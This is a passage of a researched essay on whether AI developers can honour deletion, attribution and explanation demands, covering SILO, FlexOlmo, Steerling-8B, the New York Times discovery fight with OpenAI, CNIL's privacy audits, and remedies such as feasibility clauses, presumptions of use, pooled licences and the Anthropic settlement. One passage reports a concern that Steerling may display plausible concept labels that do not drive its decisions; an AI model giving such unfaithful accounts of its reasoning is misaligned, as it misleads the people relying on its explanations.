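SILO's store meets demands for deletion and source naming almost as well as the shop's customer database does. It does less for a company that wants to avoid a copyright claim, because a store that contains a novel contains a copy of it, whether or not a model's weights can contain copies. Min and colleagues hope that being able to withdraw works and credit their owners would strengthen a fair use defence, but they acknowledge that the design doesn't remove the legal risk.

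The researchers also divided SILO's data by copyright status, which is a poor guide to whether a text contains personal data. A published court decision can be free of copyright and still name a private person. The researchers did not filter personal information out of the training text, so a person named there would have the same difficulty with SILO's weights as with any other model's.

A developer could go further and keep individual facts out of the weights. When the training text contains "Maria Keller works in Graz", the software would replace "Graz" with a database query and leave that word out of the error calculation, so it wouldn't push the weights towards "Graz". An employee could then correct Keller's employer or town by changing one row, as in the shop. But software would have to recognise such facts among trillions of tokens before training, and any it missed would go into the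 weights as usual. The model could also learn the city from the next sentence, which might mention her office near the Schlossberg.

### Modules that can be left out

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, divide the weights themselves. The idea resembles SISA, which trains separate networks on separate shards, but the parts of FlexOlmo work together as one model, and each owner of a dataset gets a part of its own:

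1. The developer trains an ordinary model with 7 billion weights on public web text.
2. Each owner copies the model's feed-forward layers and trains the copy on its own data. The original layers run alongside it but stay fixed, so that the copy learns to work with them.
3. The owner hands over this trained module without handing over the data. A short list of numbers comes with it, describing the kind of text it suits.
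4. In the combined model, a component called the router compares these lists with the current activations at each layer. It picks the best-matching modules for each token and mixes their outputs.

To withdraw a dataset, the developer deletes its module and its list. No other module was trained on that dataset, so the remaining model is the one that would have existed if the owner had never taken part. This guarantee is strongest if the developer skips an optional last step, which adjusts the router using public documents chosen because they resemble the private ones. Skipping it lowered the full model's average score only from 52.4 to 51.3.

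The full model had eight modules, one for public text and seven for subjects such as news, code and academic papers. It had 37 billion weights and used 20 billion of them for each token. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its performance on unrelated tasks. However, the owners were simulated, and the news articles came from a public web collection.

For a smaller version with four modules, the researchers also trained conventional models on all the data at once:

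| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo with four modules | 47.8 |
| Conventional training, same amount of computation | 46.3 |
| Conventional training, same data and twice the computation | 51.5 |

Separate training therefore produced a score 3.7 points below the best alternative, but no lower than that of an alternative with the same computing budget. FlexOlmo takes more computation to run because it uses 20 billion weights per token, nearly three times as many as the 7-billion-weight model it started from.

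This design suits a publisher whose licence runs out, or a hospital that wants to withdraw from a joint project. It helps an individual much less. If a newspaper article about Keller went into the news module, the developer could delete the whole module or train a new one without the article. A new module takes 50 billion tokens of training, less than 4% of the total for all parts. But if her name appeared in the public web text, the developer would have to retrain the public model from the start. The modules would need retraining too, because each owner trained its module to work with that particular public model.

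Naming sources is also only partly solved. The developer can see which modules the router used, but the router typically uses several at once, often including the public module, and the combination varies between layers. An answer that used the news module may not depend on any news article. The developer could test this by removing the module and asking again, but even if the answer changed, that would only trace it to a collection of articles, not to a particular one.

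Within each module, the weights mix documents as in any other model, and the module can memorise some of its training text. Shi and colleagues gave several models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematical documents and generated ten continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if at least one continuation was 90% similar to the original. A module trained on those documents reproduced 1.6% of them when used on its own, and the combined model reproduced 0.7%. A model that had never seen the documents reproduced 0.1%, probably because some openings largely determine what follows. The researchers advise owners of sensitive data to use a training method that limits how much any single document can affect the weights.

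### Concepts with names

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, keeps one set of weights and tries to make it readable. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a model with 8 billion weights that can trace each token it generates to parts of the prompt, to concepts people understand, and to its training data. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes. Before it chooses words, its activations pass through a layer whose positions stand for concepts. During training, the developers reward the model for activating the concepts that fit the text.

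The company says that Steerling, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report, says that the method worked across a thousandfold range of computing budgets without limiting the models' performance. If that is right, a model can have readable concepts with little loss of performance, at least up to 8 billion weights.

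The link to training data is looser than the announcement suggests. The technical report describes retrieving *similar* training data for an output. A passage about the same concepts may well have shaped the answer, but similarity alone doesn't prove that it did, any more than OLMoTrace's matching words do. According to Guide Labs' documentation, the downloadable version doesn't directly support this tracing. The company offers it through a platform that was open only by invitation when *Introducing Clarity* (2026) presented it in June.

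Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that made the model explain how to build explosives. The operator looks up which concepts and training documents contributed to the answer, then suppresses those concepts while the model is running. The company calls such interventions "unlearning" in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, but by the distinction that Bogen and colleagues draw, this is suppression, because the weights keep whatever they learned from the documents. It also works best for subjects that have a concept of their own. Explosives may have one, but a tax adviser in Graz almost certainly doesn't, and suppressing everything about tax advisers would affect far more than the information about her.

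Steerling's concepts are more relevant to the demand for explanations. A bank could report that "high debts" drove a refusal without drawing and interpreting a circuit. Such reports might not be faithful, according to a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*. Because the developers train the model to activate the right labels, it might learn to display plausible concepts that have no real effect on its decisions.

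The explosives example is some evidence against this, since suppressing the concepts changed the answer, but it doesn't show that every label is accurate. The bank could run the same test on Keller's refusal by suppressing "high debts" and running her application again. If the model still refused her, her debts might not have mattered, or her income alone might have been enough for a refusal.

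## How does a demand that a model cannot meet come to light?

Maria Keller can't run experiments on her bank's model or search a developer's training data. If a company refuses her request, she can't tell whether it faces a technical limit, wants to avoid a cost or is protecting a secret. Individual requests, lawsuits, regulators' tests and public consultations can all reveal such refusals, but some let an outsider check far more than others.

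### Asking the company

The easiest way to find out is to send a request and see how the developer responds. In a letter to California's privacy agency, Dincer and colleagues (2024) describe requests that researchers sent to seven AI developers under state law. The researchers asked each developer for all data about the requester that it had used to train a model, and for anything a model had memorised about the requester.

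| Company | Reply |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Directions to order history, the privacy policy and a portal for account data |
| Anthropic | Confirmation of receipt, with a notice that it might verify the requester's identity |
| Google | Confirmation of receipt |
| Inflection AI | The privacy policy, then instructions to type an export command into its chatbot |
| Meta | Notice that it could not process the request without examples of the person's data in its models' outputs |
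| Microsoft | Two files of usage and search data, without explanation |
| OpenAI | Automated instructions for exporting chats, deleting an account and correcting data |

None of the companies disclosed any training data. Only Meta said it was unable to process the request, and even Meta did not claim that a search was technically impossible. Dincer and colleagues leave open whether the companies replied this way out of ignorance or by choice.

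An evasive reply from an AI developer is weak evidence of a technical limit in its model, because companies that keep personal data in ordinary databases often answer access requests badly too. Digital Watch's *NOYB highlights access request failures* reports that the campaign group noyb found organisations had ignored or inadequately answered 83.5% of the access requests it reviewed.

Meta's reply also reversed Keller's problem, because a person would have to extract her own data before the company would look for it. The company could give a more useful answer by testing its model with prompts, as CNIL recommends for deletion requests. According to *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025), it would also have to explain that nobody can extract everything, that the model may invent details and that the results are approximations. Complaints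 to an authority can produce a fuller explanation, as noyb's complaint about a wrong birthday did.

### Searching under a court order

A court can order a company to open its data to inspection and require its employees to testify under oath. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers later brought similar cases. The publishers' experts have inspected the training data for the models behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI said amounted to several hundred terabytes of text. OpenAI provided the computers in a controlled environment, and installed software and loaded data on them at the publishers' request.

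The two sides disagree about how well this worked. In a joint letter to the court from November 2024, the publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said OpenAI had refused to install some software and installed other software late. OpenAI answered that the publishers' consultants had overloaded the file system with malformed searches. Later that month, the publishers reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased the publishers' programs and search results from one machine. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI attributes the loss to a setup change that the publishers had requested and says they only had to repeat their searches.

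After 27 person-days of work by lawyers and experts, the publishers found millions of their works. This is strong evidence that the articles were in the training data. The evidence doesn't show how much of the articles the weights retained, so the publishers also asked for records of ChatGPT's answers.

The publishers first requested 120 million conversations and then accepted 20 million as a start. Suppose ChatGPT reproduced an article in one of every 7 million conversations. A random sample of 20 million would contain about three such cases on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 6%. The sample can therefore reveal rare copying, but only if it is random. The publishers say OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the chosen conversations because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They argue that conversations in which ChatGPT looked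 up web pages are now underrepresented.

An output filter can also distort such evidence by hiding memorised text. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more records from before it added a filter against reproducing books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The sharpest dispute concerns what OpenAI said it could search. In September 2024, it told the court that it did "not currently have tools to search" its training data efficiently. In May 2025, an employee declared that searching a large set of conversations for particular content would require a custom system. The same employee testified on OpenAI's behalf about this kind of copying after preparing for between two and five hours, and answered "don't know" more than 40 times. Wang (2026) found in *Opinion & Order Re: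 Monaco Deposition* that the employee was not sufficiently prepared and that OpenAI's lawyer had obstructed the questioning with needless objections.

He testified again in April 2026. In a motion for sanctions that July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) argue that this testimony contradicts OpenAI's earlier statements. They allege that OpenAI had already searched for their articles as part of an internal project called Giraffe. Many key passages are blacked out in the public version of the motion. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). In its formal answer, the company accused the publishers of trying to avoid proving their case (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*).

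Whoever is right, a court can test such statements in ways that Keller cannot. Wang has warned that sanctions could include payments or a recommendation to treat certain answers as OpenAI's admissions. But this route is slow and expensive. O'Brien and Noveck report that the Times has spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies. Its case against OpenAI was still awaiting a ruling on fair use in early November, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. GEMA needed no such inspection against Suno, because it could use the generator's answers to prompts GEMA wrote itself.

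### Testing the model itself

A regulator doesn't have to rely on either side's account if it can test the model. In June 2025 CNIL launched PANAME, short for Privacy Auditing of AI Models, with the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and two other French partners (CNIL's *PANAME* (2025)). They are developing software that tests whether someone can extract or re-identify personal data from a model. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invited companies and public bodies to try the software from April 2026 and scheduled its publication for that autumn.

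One of the planned tests is membership inference, which developers also use to check unlearning. It looks for unusually low error on a text, because models often have this on text they were trained on. To judge what is unusual, testers can train comparison models, called shadow models. Suppose several shadow models trained without Keller's page have an average error of 3.0 on its text, typically varying by 0.2. If the company's model has an error of 2.2, it is four times that variation below the average, so the page, or something very similar, was probably in its training data.

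This works better if the tester can see the model's probabilities or the slopes of its error, which a chatbot's users normally can't. Having to train shadow models is also a serious obstacle to testing large systems. A hospital can train several more small classifiers, but a shadow model of a leading chatbot could cost about as much as the chatbot.

Participants in the trial phase volunteer to test their own models and may not use the results to make decisions about individuals. Keller therefore couldn't use PANAME to find out whether a chatbot has retained her data. But CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* requires a provider that considers its system outside the GDPR to document the results of re-identification attacks. Free, standard software would make it harder for a provider to argue that such tests are too difficult.

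### What people say in consultations

Respondents to a consultation can say whether a demand is feasible, but nobody has to give evidence under oath or open a model to inspection. When the UK's data protection authority, the ICO, consulted on people's rights in generative AI, the campaign group Privacy International answered that the major models cannot uphold those rights. It argued that regulators can't permit such technology merely for the sake of innovation (*PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI*).

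*Why data subjects' rights to LLM training data are not relevant*, a commentary published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, starts from much the same technical premise and reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that deleting training data has no effect on existing models, and that nobody can yet remove what those models learned from it. It therefore favours anonymised training data and safeguards on outputs over individual requests. The technical claim gains some support from being accepted by both sides, but each side also needs it for its argument.

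The consultation's most practical result is that the developer has to prove the limit. According to the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, a developer that claims it can't identify someone in its data must explain this to the person and demonstrate why.

### When the question is about the wrong thing

A court that confuses a model with the software around it can make a demand look impossible or easy. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, argues that the Hungarian court in *Like Company v Google* conflated "chatbot", "large language model" and "search engine" in its questions to the EU's highest court, and mixed questions about training with questions about what the chatbot displays.

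A company can stop a chatbot from retrieving an article far more easily than it can remove the article from the model's weights. If a court ordered Google to delete an article from "the chatbot", Google could truthfully say that deleting it from the weights is impractical, even if the chatbot was retrieving the article from a search index.

Companies can benefit from the same confusion. Google argued at the hearing that chatbots generate new text and do not retrieve stored articles, Courthouse News reported. This describes a language model on its own, but leaves out the retrieval software that the Advocate General presumed had supplied the article. In the New York Times case, the Wikimedia Foundation treated the model and retrieval separately. Rijo reports that it considers training probably fair use, but not fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers.

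### Impossible, expensive or unwelcome?

Once an outsider knows which part of the system a claim concerns, they can ask whether any method works, what it costs and whether the company has another reason to refuse.

| Claim | What the evidence shows | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can list everything a model's weights hold about a person | No known method does this | Has held |
| Nobody can make a trained model forget | Retraining without the data works, but no cheaper method has reliably matched it | Holds only for the cheaper methods |
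| OpenAI could not search its training data efficiently in 2024 | The publishers' experts found millions of works within weeks | A matter of cost and effort |
| OpenAI could not deliver 20 million conversations by 14 November 2025 | It delivered them on 15 December | True only of the date |

The first claim has held because nobody can try every prompt. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) contrasts this with a lookup table, where an engineer can test every input and see which ones return a person's data. A table with a million entries takes a million tests, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, prompts of ten tokens. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take far longer than the age of the universe. A company can still test a sensible selection of prompts, so this limit doesn't excuse it from testing.

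The claim about the deadline shows why the exact wording matters. OpenAI (2025) called delivery by 14 November "inappropriate and impossible" because it first had to remove identifying details from the conversations. It expected to finish that by the end of the month, so it was arguing for a later date. Similarly, a company that doesn't "currently" have a tool may be able to build one.

A rough calculation can help distinguish an impossible demand from a laborious one. Suppose OpenAI's training data came to 300 terabytes. A computer reading one gigabyte per second would get through it in about three and a half days, and a hundred such computers would need 50 minutes. Preparing the files and recognising altered copies would add a lot of work, but nothing about neural networks prevents this, because it is a search of files. OLMoTrace, a tool from another developer, searches a dataset perhaps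 a sixteenth of that size in seconds.

A counterexample is often the quickest way to refute a claim that a demand can't be met. OpenAI acknowledges that Wang relied on Anthropic's willingness to hand over five million conversations in another case, but objects that Anthropic's decision sets no precedent and doesn't justify invading the privacy of ChatGPT's users. The example shows that a developer can produce millions of conversations. It doesn't answer the privacy objection, which a court can take seriously without treating it as a technical limit.

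A company's own conduct can also be evidence of what it is able to do. The publishers allege that soon after the Times sued, OpenAI searched some of its logs for the copied passages attached to the complaint. A court protocol in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, one of the related cases, also required OpenAI to search two samples of five million records each for the publishers' names, their web domains and the word "paywall". Finding every altered passage from millions of articles is much harder than searching for a few keywords, so neither example proves that OpenAI could have done it easily.

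OpenAI's witness estimated how much engineering time and money it would have taken to search the conversations, but the amounts are redacted in the public filings, so outsiders cannot check them. A useful estimate would give the working hours, the computing time and the assumptions behind both, so that an independent engineer could recalculate the cost and look for a cheaper method.

Finding such an engineer can be hard because people who understand these systems often work for competitors. OpenAI tried to keep confidential documents from one of the publishers' experts, a computer scientist employed by another AI company. Wang let the expert see them because OpenAI had not shown that the expert's employer was a "meaningful competitor" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails to Block AI Researcher From Seeing Files in NYT Row* (2025)).

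Independent access to a model matters most when a company claims that no method exists for meeting a demand, because neither a cost estimate nor a rival's example can confirm that claim. The claim becomes more credible when people with full access to a model try to do what the company calls impossible and fail. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' 14 attempts to erase a digit provide such evidence, but only for small networks. Outsiders cannot run the same test on the leading developers' unreleased weights.

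## What do lawmakers, courts and developers accept instead?

If a developer convinces an authority that it can't find Maria Keller's data in a model's weights, the authority could still ban the model. But lawmakers and courts have mostly looked for something the developer can deliver, such as the output filters that CNIL accepts. The other substitutes differ mainly in who bears the loss when nobody knows what the weights contain.

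| Substitute | Example | What the developer has to do | Who bears the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility clause | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | As much as current techniques allow | The person affected, if those techniques fall short |
| Presumption of use | French Senate bill | Prove that it didn't use a work | The developer, if its records are incomplete |
| Pooled licence | Indian proposal | Pay a share of its revenue | Authors whose works were worth more than their share |
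| Settlement | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Pay for past conduct | Owners outside the settlement |

### As far as technically feasible

Some laws allow for technical limits in the duty itself. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark outputs, but the marking must be effective and robust only "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

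South Korea applies a similar limit to explanations. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that the act's strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare, energy and hiring. A company that offers such a system must have a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria behind them and an overview of the training data. This requirement applies only "within technically feasible limits", according to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*.

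| | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | South Korea, high-impact AI | GDPR, Article 5(1)(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Mark outputs | Explain results, criteria and training data | Erase or correct inaccurate data |
| Limit | What is technically feasible | What is technically feasible | "Every reasonable step" |
| Does the clause mention cost? | Yes | No | No, but it can affect what is reasonable |
| Does it mention technical progress? | Yes, through the state of the art | No | No |

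Under all three laws, the company first decides what is feasible, and it knows more about its system than anyone who might disagree. An authority can then overrule it. In South Korea, the minister of science can investigate suspected violations, including failures to explain results to users, according to Shin & Kim, a Seoul law firm. In the EU, market surveillance or data protection authorities decide, and the courts make the final decision.

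The duties should become stricter as techniques improve. Article 50(2) is the clearest on this. If watermarks that survive paraphrasing became standard, a provider could no longer defend one that disappears when a user changes a quarter of the words. CNIL has warned companies that refuse to retrain their models that the GDPR's "reasonable" standard can become stricter in the same way. The Korean clause sets no benchmark, so the ministry would have to decide when a new method has made better explanations feasible.

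However, a technique counts towards the EU's state of the art only if it is *generally acknowledged*. A company that discovers a better method may therefore have little reason to publish it, because publishing could raise the standard for everyone, including itself.

None of the clauses makes clear which system "feasible" refers to. A bank that approves loans by two written rules can explain every refusal, but a bank that uses a neural network can't explain its refusals as fully. If an authority considers only what is feasible for the system each bank chose, the second bank owes its customers less explanation because it chose the less transparent system. If the authority considers what is feasible for any bank that decides on loans, both owe the same. The GDPR's wording most easily allows the second reading, since choosing a different system can be a reasonable step.

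### Presuming that a work was used

A novelist who sues a developer normally has to prove that it used her book, although the evidence is in the developer's files. A French bill introduced by Senator Laure Darcos would change who has to prove what. Dreyfus' *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026) stresses that it creates no new intellectual property right. Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) quotes most of its single article, which works as follows in a civil case:

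1. The owner presents a clue, either about how the developer built or ran its system or about what the system produced.
2. If the clue makes it plausible that the developer used the work, the court presumes that it did.
3. The developer loses on this point unless it proves otherwise.

Alexandre Rudoni, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, criticizes the bill in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) for listing a resemblance between the work and an output as a possible clue. He argues that works of the same genre or period nearly always resemble one another, so owners could bring cases on almost no evidence.

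The objection is right about weak resemblances. Suppose a developer trained a model on half of all novels, and the model can produce something vaguely similar to 60% of those novels and, because it learned the conventions of the genre, to 30% of the others. A vague resemblance then raises the probability that the developer used a given novel from 50% to only 67% (0.30 ÷ 0.45). Now suppose the model reproduces a long passage word for word from 10% of the novels it trained on, but from only 0.1% of the others, because it saw those passages quoted on websites. Such a passage raises the probability to 99%. French judges could avoid most of the problem by requiring a long word-for-word match before they call use plausible.

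Rudoni also argues that a developer can't prove it didn't use a work, because nobody can show that a work is absent from billions of parameters. But the bill is about use, and a developer that kept its complete training data can search it for the work without examining any weights. The objection is stronger for a developer that deleted its data, or for a start-up that built its product on another company's model. The bill covers providers of systems as well as models, so the start-up might have to answer for data it never saw.

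*Presumption of AI Use of Protected Works* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that France's Council of State, which advises on bills, gave the bill a generally favourable opinion on 19 March. The Council suggested that a court could appoint an expert to examine the evidence. Rudoni asks why a presumption is then necessary, since an owner can already request an expert. The presumption matters when the expert finds nothing conclusive, because the developer would then lose the case, whereas today the owner does. The bill therefore gives developers a strong reason to keep their training records, which California's AB 412 did not.

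A developer that fails to rebut the presumption can still defend itself against a copyright claim by arguing that it had a licence or that the exception for text and data mining covered its copying. Rudoni still fears that the bill would in practice amount to a presumption of liability. PROCIREP's *Tribune collective de soutien à la proposition de loi sur l'IA*, an appeal backed by film and television producers, argues that the presumption would give rights holders the leverage to negotiate licences. The digital industry warns that some models might become unavailable in France, although Boero (2026), in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*, notes that the industry doesn't name them.

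The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April 2026. Members of the National Assembly had proposed 110 amendments by mid-November, and the culture committee adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*). The far-right National Rally then slowed the debate with further amendments (Burnod, 2026, *PPL Darcos*). The bill was on the agenda for 19 November, but its allotted time ran out before members could vote.

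The European Parliament wants a similar rule for the whole EU. In its non-binding March resolution, it asked the Commission to propose a rebuttable presumption of use for any generative model or system on the EU market.

### Paying without proof of use

A law can also require developers to pay without establishing whose work they used. West Germany took this approach to home taping. GEMA, the collecting society that later sued OpenAI and Suno, wanted sellers of tape recorders to note their customers' identities so that it could pursue people who copied music. The Federal Court of Justice refused in 1964, partly because enforcement would have intruded into people's homes. The Copyright Act of 1965 instead made manufacturers pay a levy on each recorder, and collecting societies divided the money.

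A committee convened by India's industry ministry proposed a comparable system for AI in a December 2025 working paper. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, and owners couldn't refuse. Developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute it to the owners as royalties. A government-appointed committee would set the rate.

Nobody would have to trace an output to its sources, but the central body would still need a rule for dividing the pool. Suppose it has ₹100,000 to divide among three owners. A novelist has one book of 100,000 words, a newspaper has 100,000 articles of 500 words each, and a blogger has 100 posts of 500 words each.

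| Rule | Novelist | Newspaper | Blogger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amount per work | ₹1 | ₹99,899 | ₹100 |
| Equal amount per word | ₹199 | ₹99,701 | ₹100 |
| Equal amount per owner | ₹33,333 | ₹33,333 | ₹33,333 |

Each rule has an obvious flaw. Payment per work pays the same for a novel as for a short blog post, so an owner could earn more by splitting long texts into short ones. Payment per word rewards length, and under payment per owner, people could earn more by registering under several names. The body could avoid some of these problems by assigning fixed shares to books, news and music, then dividing each share by a rule that suits the medium. It could also use book sales or library loans as a rough measure of value. A regulator can audit these figures more easily than estimates of each work's influence on a model, but they are a poor measure of what the model learned from a work.

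A developer takes little risk under such a licence, because it knows the rate and no longer faces lawsuits over training on the works covered. Authors lose the right to refuse and may receive less than they could have negotiated, which is one reason publishers and authors often oppose compulsory licences. The European Parliament also opposes letting AI companies obtain a global licence for training in return for a flat-rate payment.

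Pooling works only for claims that money can satisfy. It would not help Keller, who wants a chatbot to stop naming the wrong employer.

### The Anthropic settlement

The largest payment so far came from Anthropic's settlement of a lawsuit filed in 2024 by three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use, but that this did not excuse Anthropic for downloading and keeping millions of pirated copies. The company agreed to settle that summer, before a trial over those copies.

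Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic pays $1.5 billion for books it downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. The agreement covers only the 482,460 books on an agreed list, each with an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and a timely copyright registration. The payment comes to about $3,100 per book before fees and costs. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work in most cases of this kind, so a verdict on the whole list could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion.

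The settlement avoided the difficulties of neural networks because it concerned files. The lawyers could match file names, book numbers and registrations, and didn't need to find any book in the weights. Equal payment per work was also easier to defend than it would be for India's pool, because every item on the list is a book.

| Covered by the settlement | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Downloading, scanning and keeping listed books before 26 August 2025 | The same conduct after that date |
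| Training models on listed books in the same period | A licence for future training |
| Destruction of the pirated files and copies made from them | Destruction of any model |
| | Claims about what the models output |

Anthropic must destroy both pirate libraries within 30 days of the final judgment, or when it no longer has to preserve them for litigation, and certify this in writing, according to Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025). Some authors' objections included requests to delete Anthropic's models and to make the models name their sources, which Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín rejected as beyond the scope of the settlement. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) records Anthropic's statement that it used neither pirate library to train any commercially released language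 model. If that is correct, the case differs from those in which the FTC ordered the destruction of models, because those models were developed from the disputed data.

Ahmed and colleagues found that Claude can reproduce a novel almost in full. Because outputs are excluded, an author whose novel Claude can reproduce this way may still sue over that output, even after accepting a payment for the pirated copy.

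Owners of unlisted books keep all their claims, but those claims may not be worth much. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) explains that many authors fell outside the settlement because their publishers had never registered the copyright. Without timely registration, they usually can't claim the fixed statutory damages that made the group's case so threatening, and would have to prove their actual losses. About 100 other authors and publishers, who chose to leave the settlement, have filed their own lawsuits.

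The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement had taken effect because the only appeals remaining in September concerned lawyers' fees, according to the *Status Report* (2026) by Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, the lawyers for the authors and publishers. Owners had claimed 449,731 of the listed books, and the first instalment was to be about $2,204 per book. Anthropic's last payment, of $450 million, is due by September 2027 and should bring the total to roughly $3,100 per book. If an author's contract with the publisher is still in force, the two split the money equally by default. The first payments were scheduled for the week of 23 November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

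The settlement let Anthropic pay a known amount rather than face an unpredictable risk. It gives other developers a good reason not to download pirated books, but little reason to build models whose training sources they can name or remove.

### Should inability be an excuse?

People who would excuse a company rely on a legal principle, dating back to Roman law, that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that one way lawmakers can fail to make law at all is by demanding the impossible. If every developer is in breach, an authority can punish whichever one it dislikes. Companies also have no reason to try harder if their best effort is as unlawful as making no effort.

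On this view, lawmakers should rewrite the duties to target harm. A law could bar a chatbot from revealing Keller's address or accusing her of crimes, and let the developer choose between retraining, filters and refusals. Anyone could test whether the chatbot complied, which isn't true of a duty to erase her from the weights.

But a rule based only on harmful outputs would leave out some interests that existing laws protect. Keller may object to a company using her medical history even if no chatbot repeats it. The Anthropic settlement compensated authors for the copying itself, without proof that Claude's answers had reduced their sales.

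The opposing view is that a company can always comply with the duties by not using the system. noyb and Privacy International make a similar argument about chatbots. The French constitutional court applied the same reasoning to public authorities in 2018, when it barred them from making decisions based solely on an algorithm they can't explain. A bank doesn't have to use a neural network for loans either. If the law excuses the bank because its network is opaque, a competitor that decides by two rules and prints them in every refusal letter has taken on that burden needlessly.

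This argument is convincing for loans, where the simple models that Rudin favours would often work about as well. It is weaker for a general chatbot, which no short list of rules could replace. Taking every chatbot off the market because developers can't erase each person's data exactly would deprive hundreds of millions of people of a tool they mostly use without harming anyone.

### When rules came before the technology

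Lawmakers have sometimes demanded what no company could yet do. In 1970 the US Congress required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions by 90% by the 1975 model year. The carmakers said they couldn't meet the deadline. In 1973 a federal appeals court told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to reconsider its refusal to postpone the deadline, and the agency granted an extra year with weaker interim limits. Even so, most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. The full cuts proved achievable, but later than Congress had first required. After Congress granted further delays, the limits took effect in 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide.

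California was less successful with electric cars. Legal pressure can speed up research, but it can't guarantee a result by a chosen year. In 1990 the state required that 2% of the cars large manufacturers sold there in 1998 produce no emissions. It dropped the 1998 requirement in 1996 because batteries hadn't improved fast enough.

In a third case, the duty fell on the wrong companies. American law required oil refiners to buy a minimum amount of fuel made from plant fibres such as grass and wood, or pay for credits instead. Other companies were supposed to make this fuel, but they made almost none. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down the quota for 2012 because the EPA had set its forecast high to encourage production. The judges pointed out that the refiners under pressure could do little to make the new industry grow.

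Output marking resembles the car limits most closely. Regulators can measure how often a detector recognises marked text, much as they can measure exhaust gases, and the providers who must comply control the software. The law also seems to have prompted providers to act. Aaronson proposed a text watermark in 2022, but OpenAI and Mistral announced theirs only in the autumn of 2026, when the EU's deadlines had arrived.

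Tests of outputs can't confirm that data has been deleted from a model's weights. A lawmaker who wants to force progress on deletion would therefore have to regulate the process, for example by requiring the periodic retraining that CNIL suggests. This would limit how long a person has to wait for deletion, though the current weights would stay unchanged until the next retraining.

The duty to explain decisions under Article 86 raises the refiners' problem, because it falls on the bank even if another company built the model. But unlike the refiners, who couldn't avoid their quota by switching suppliers, a bank can refuse to buy a model it can't explain. If enough banks did so, developers would have a commercial reason to build models that banks can explain. A feasibility clause would preserve that incentive if it required whatever explanation is feasible for the task, such as deciding on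 a loan, and not just for the system the bank bought.
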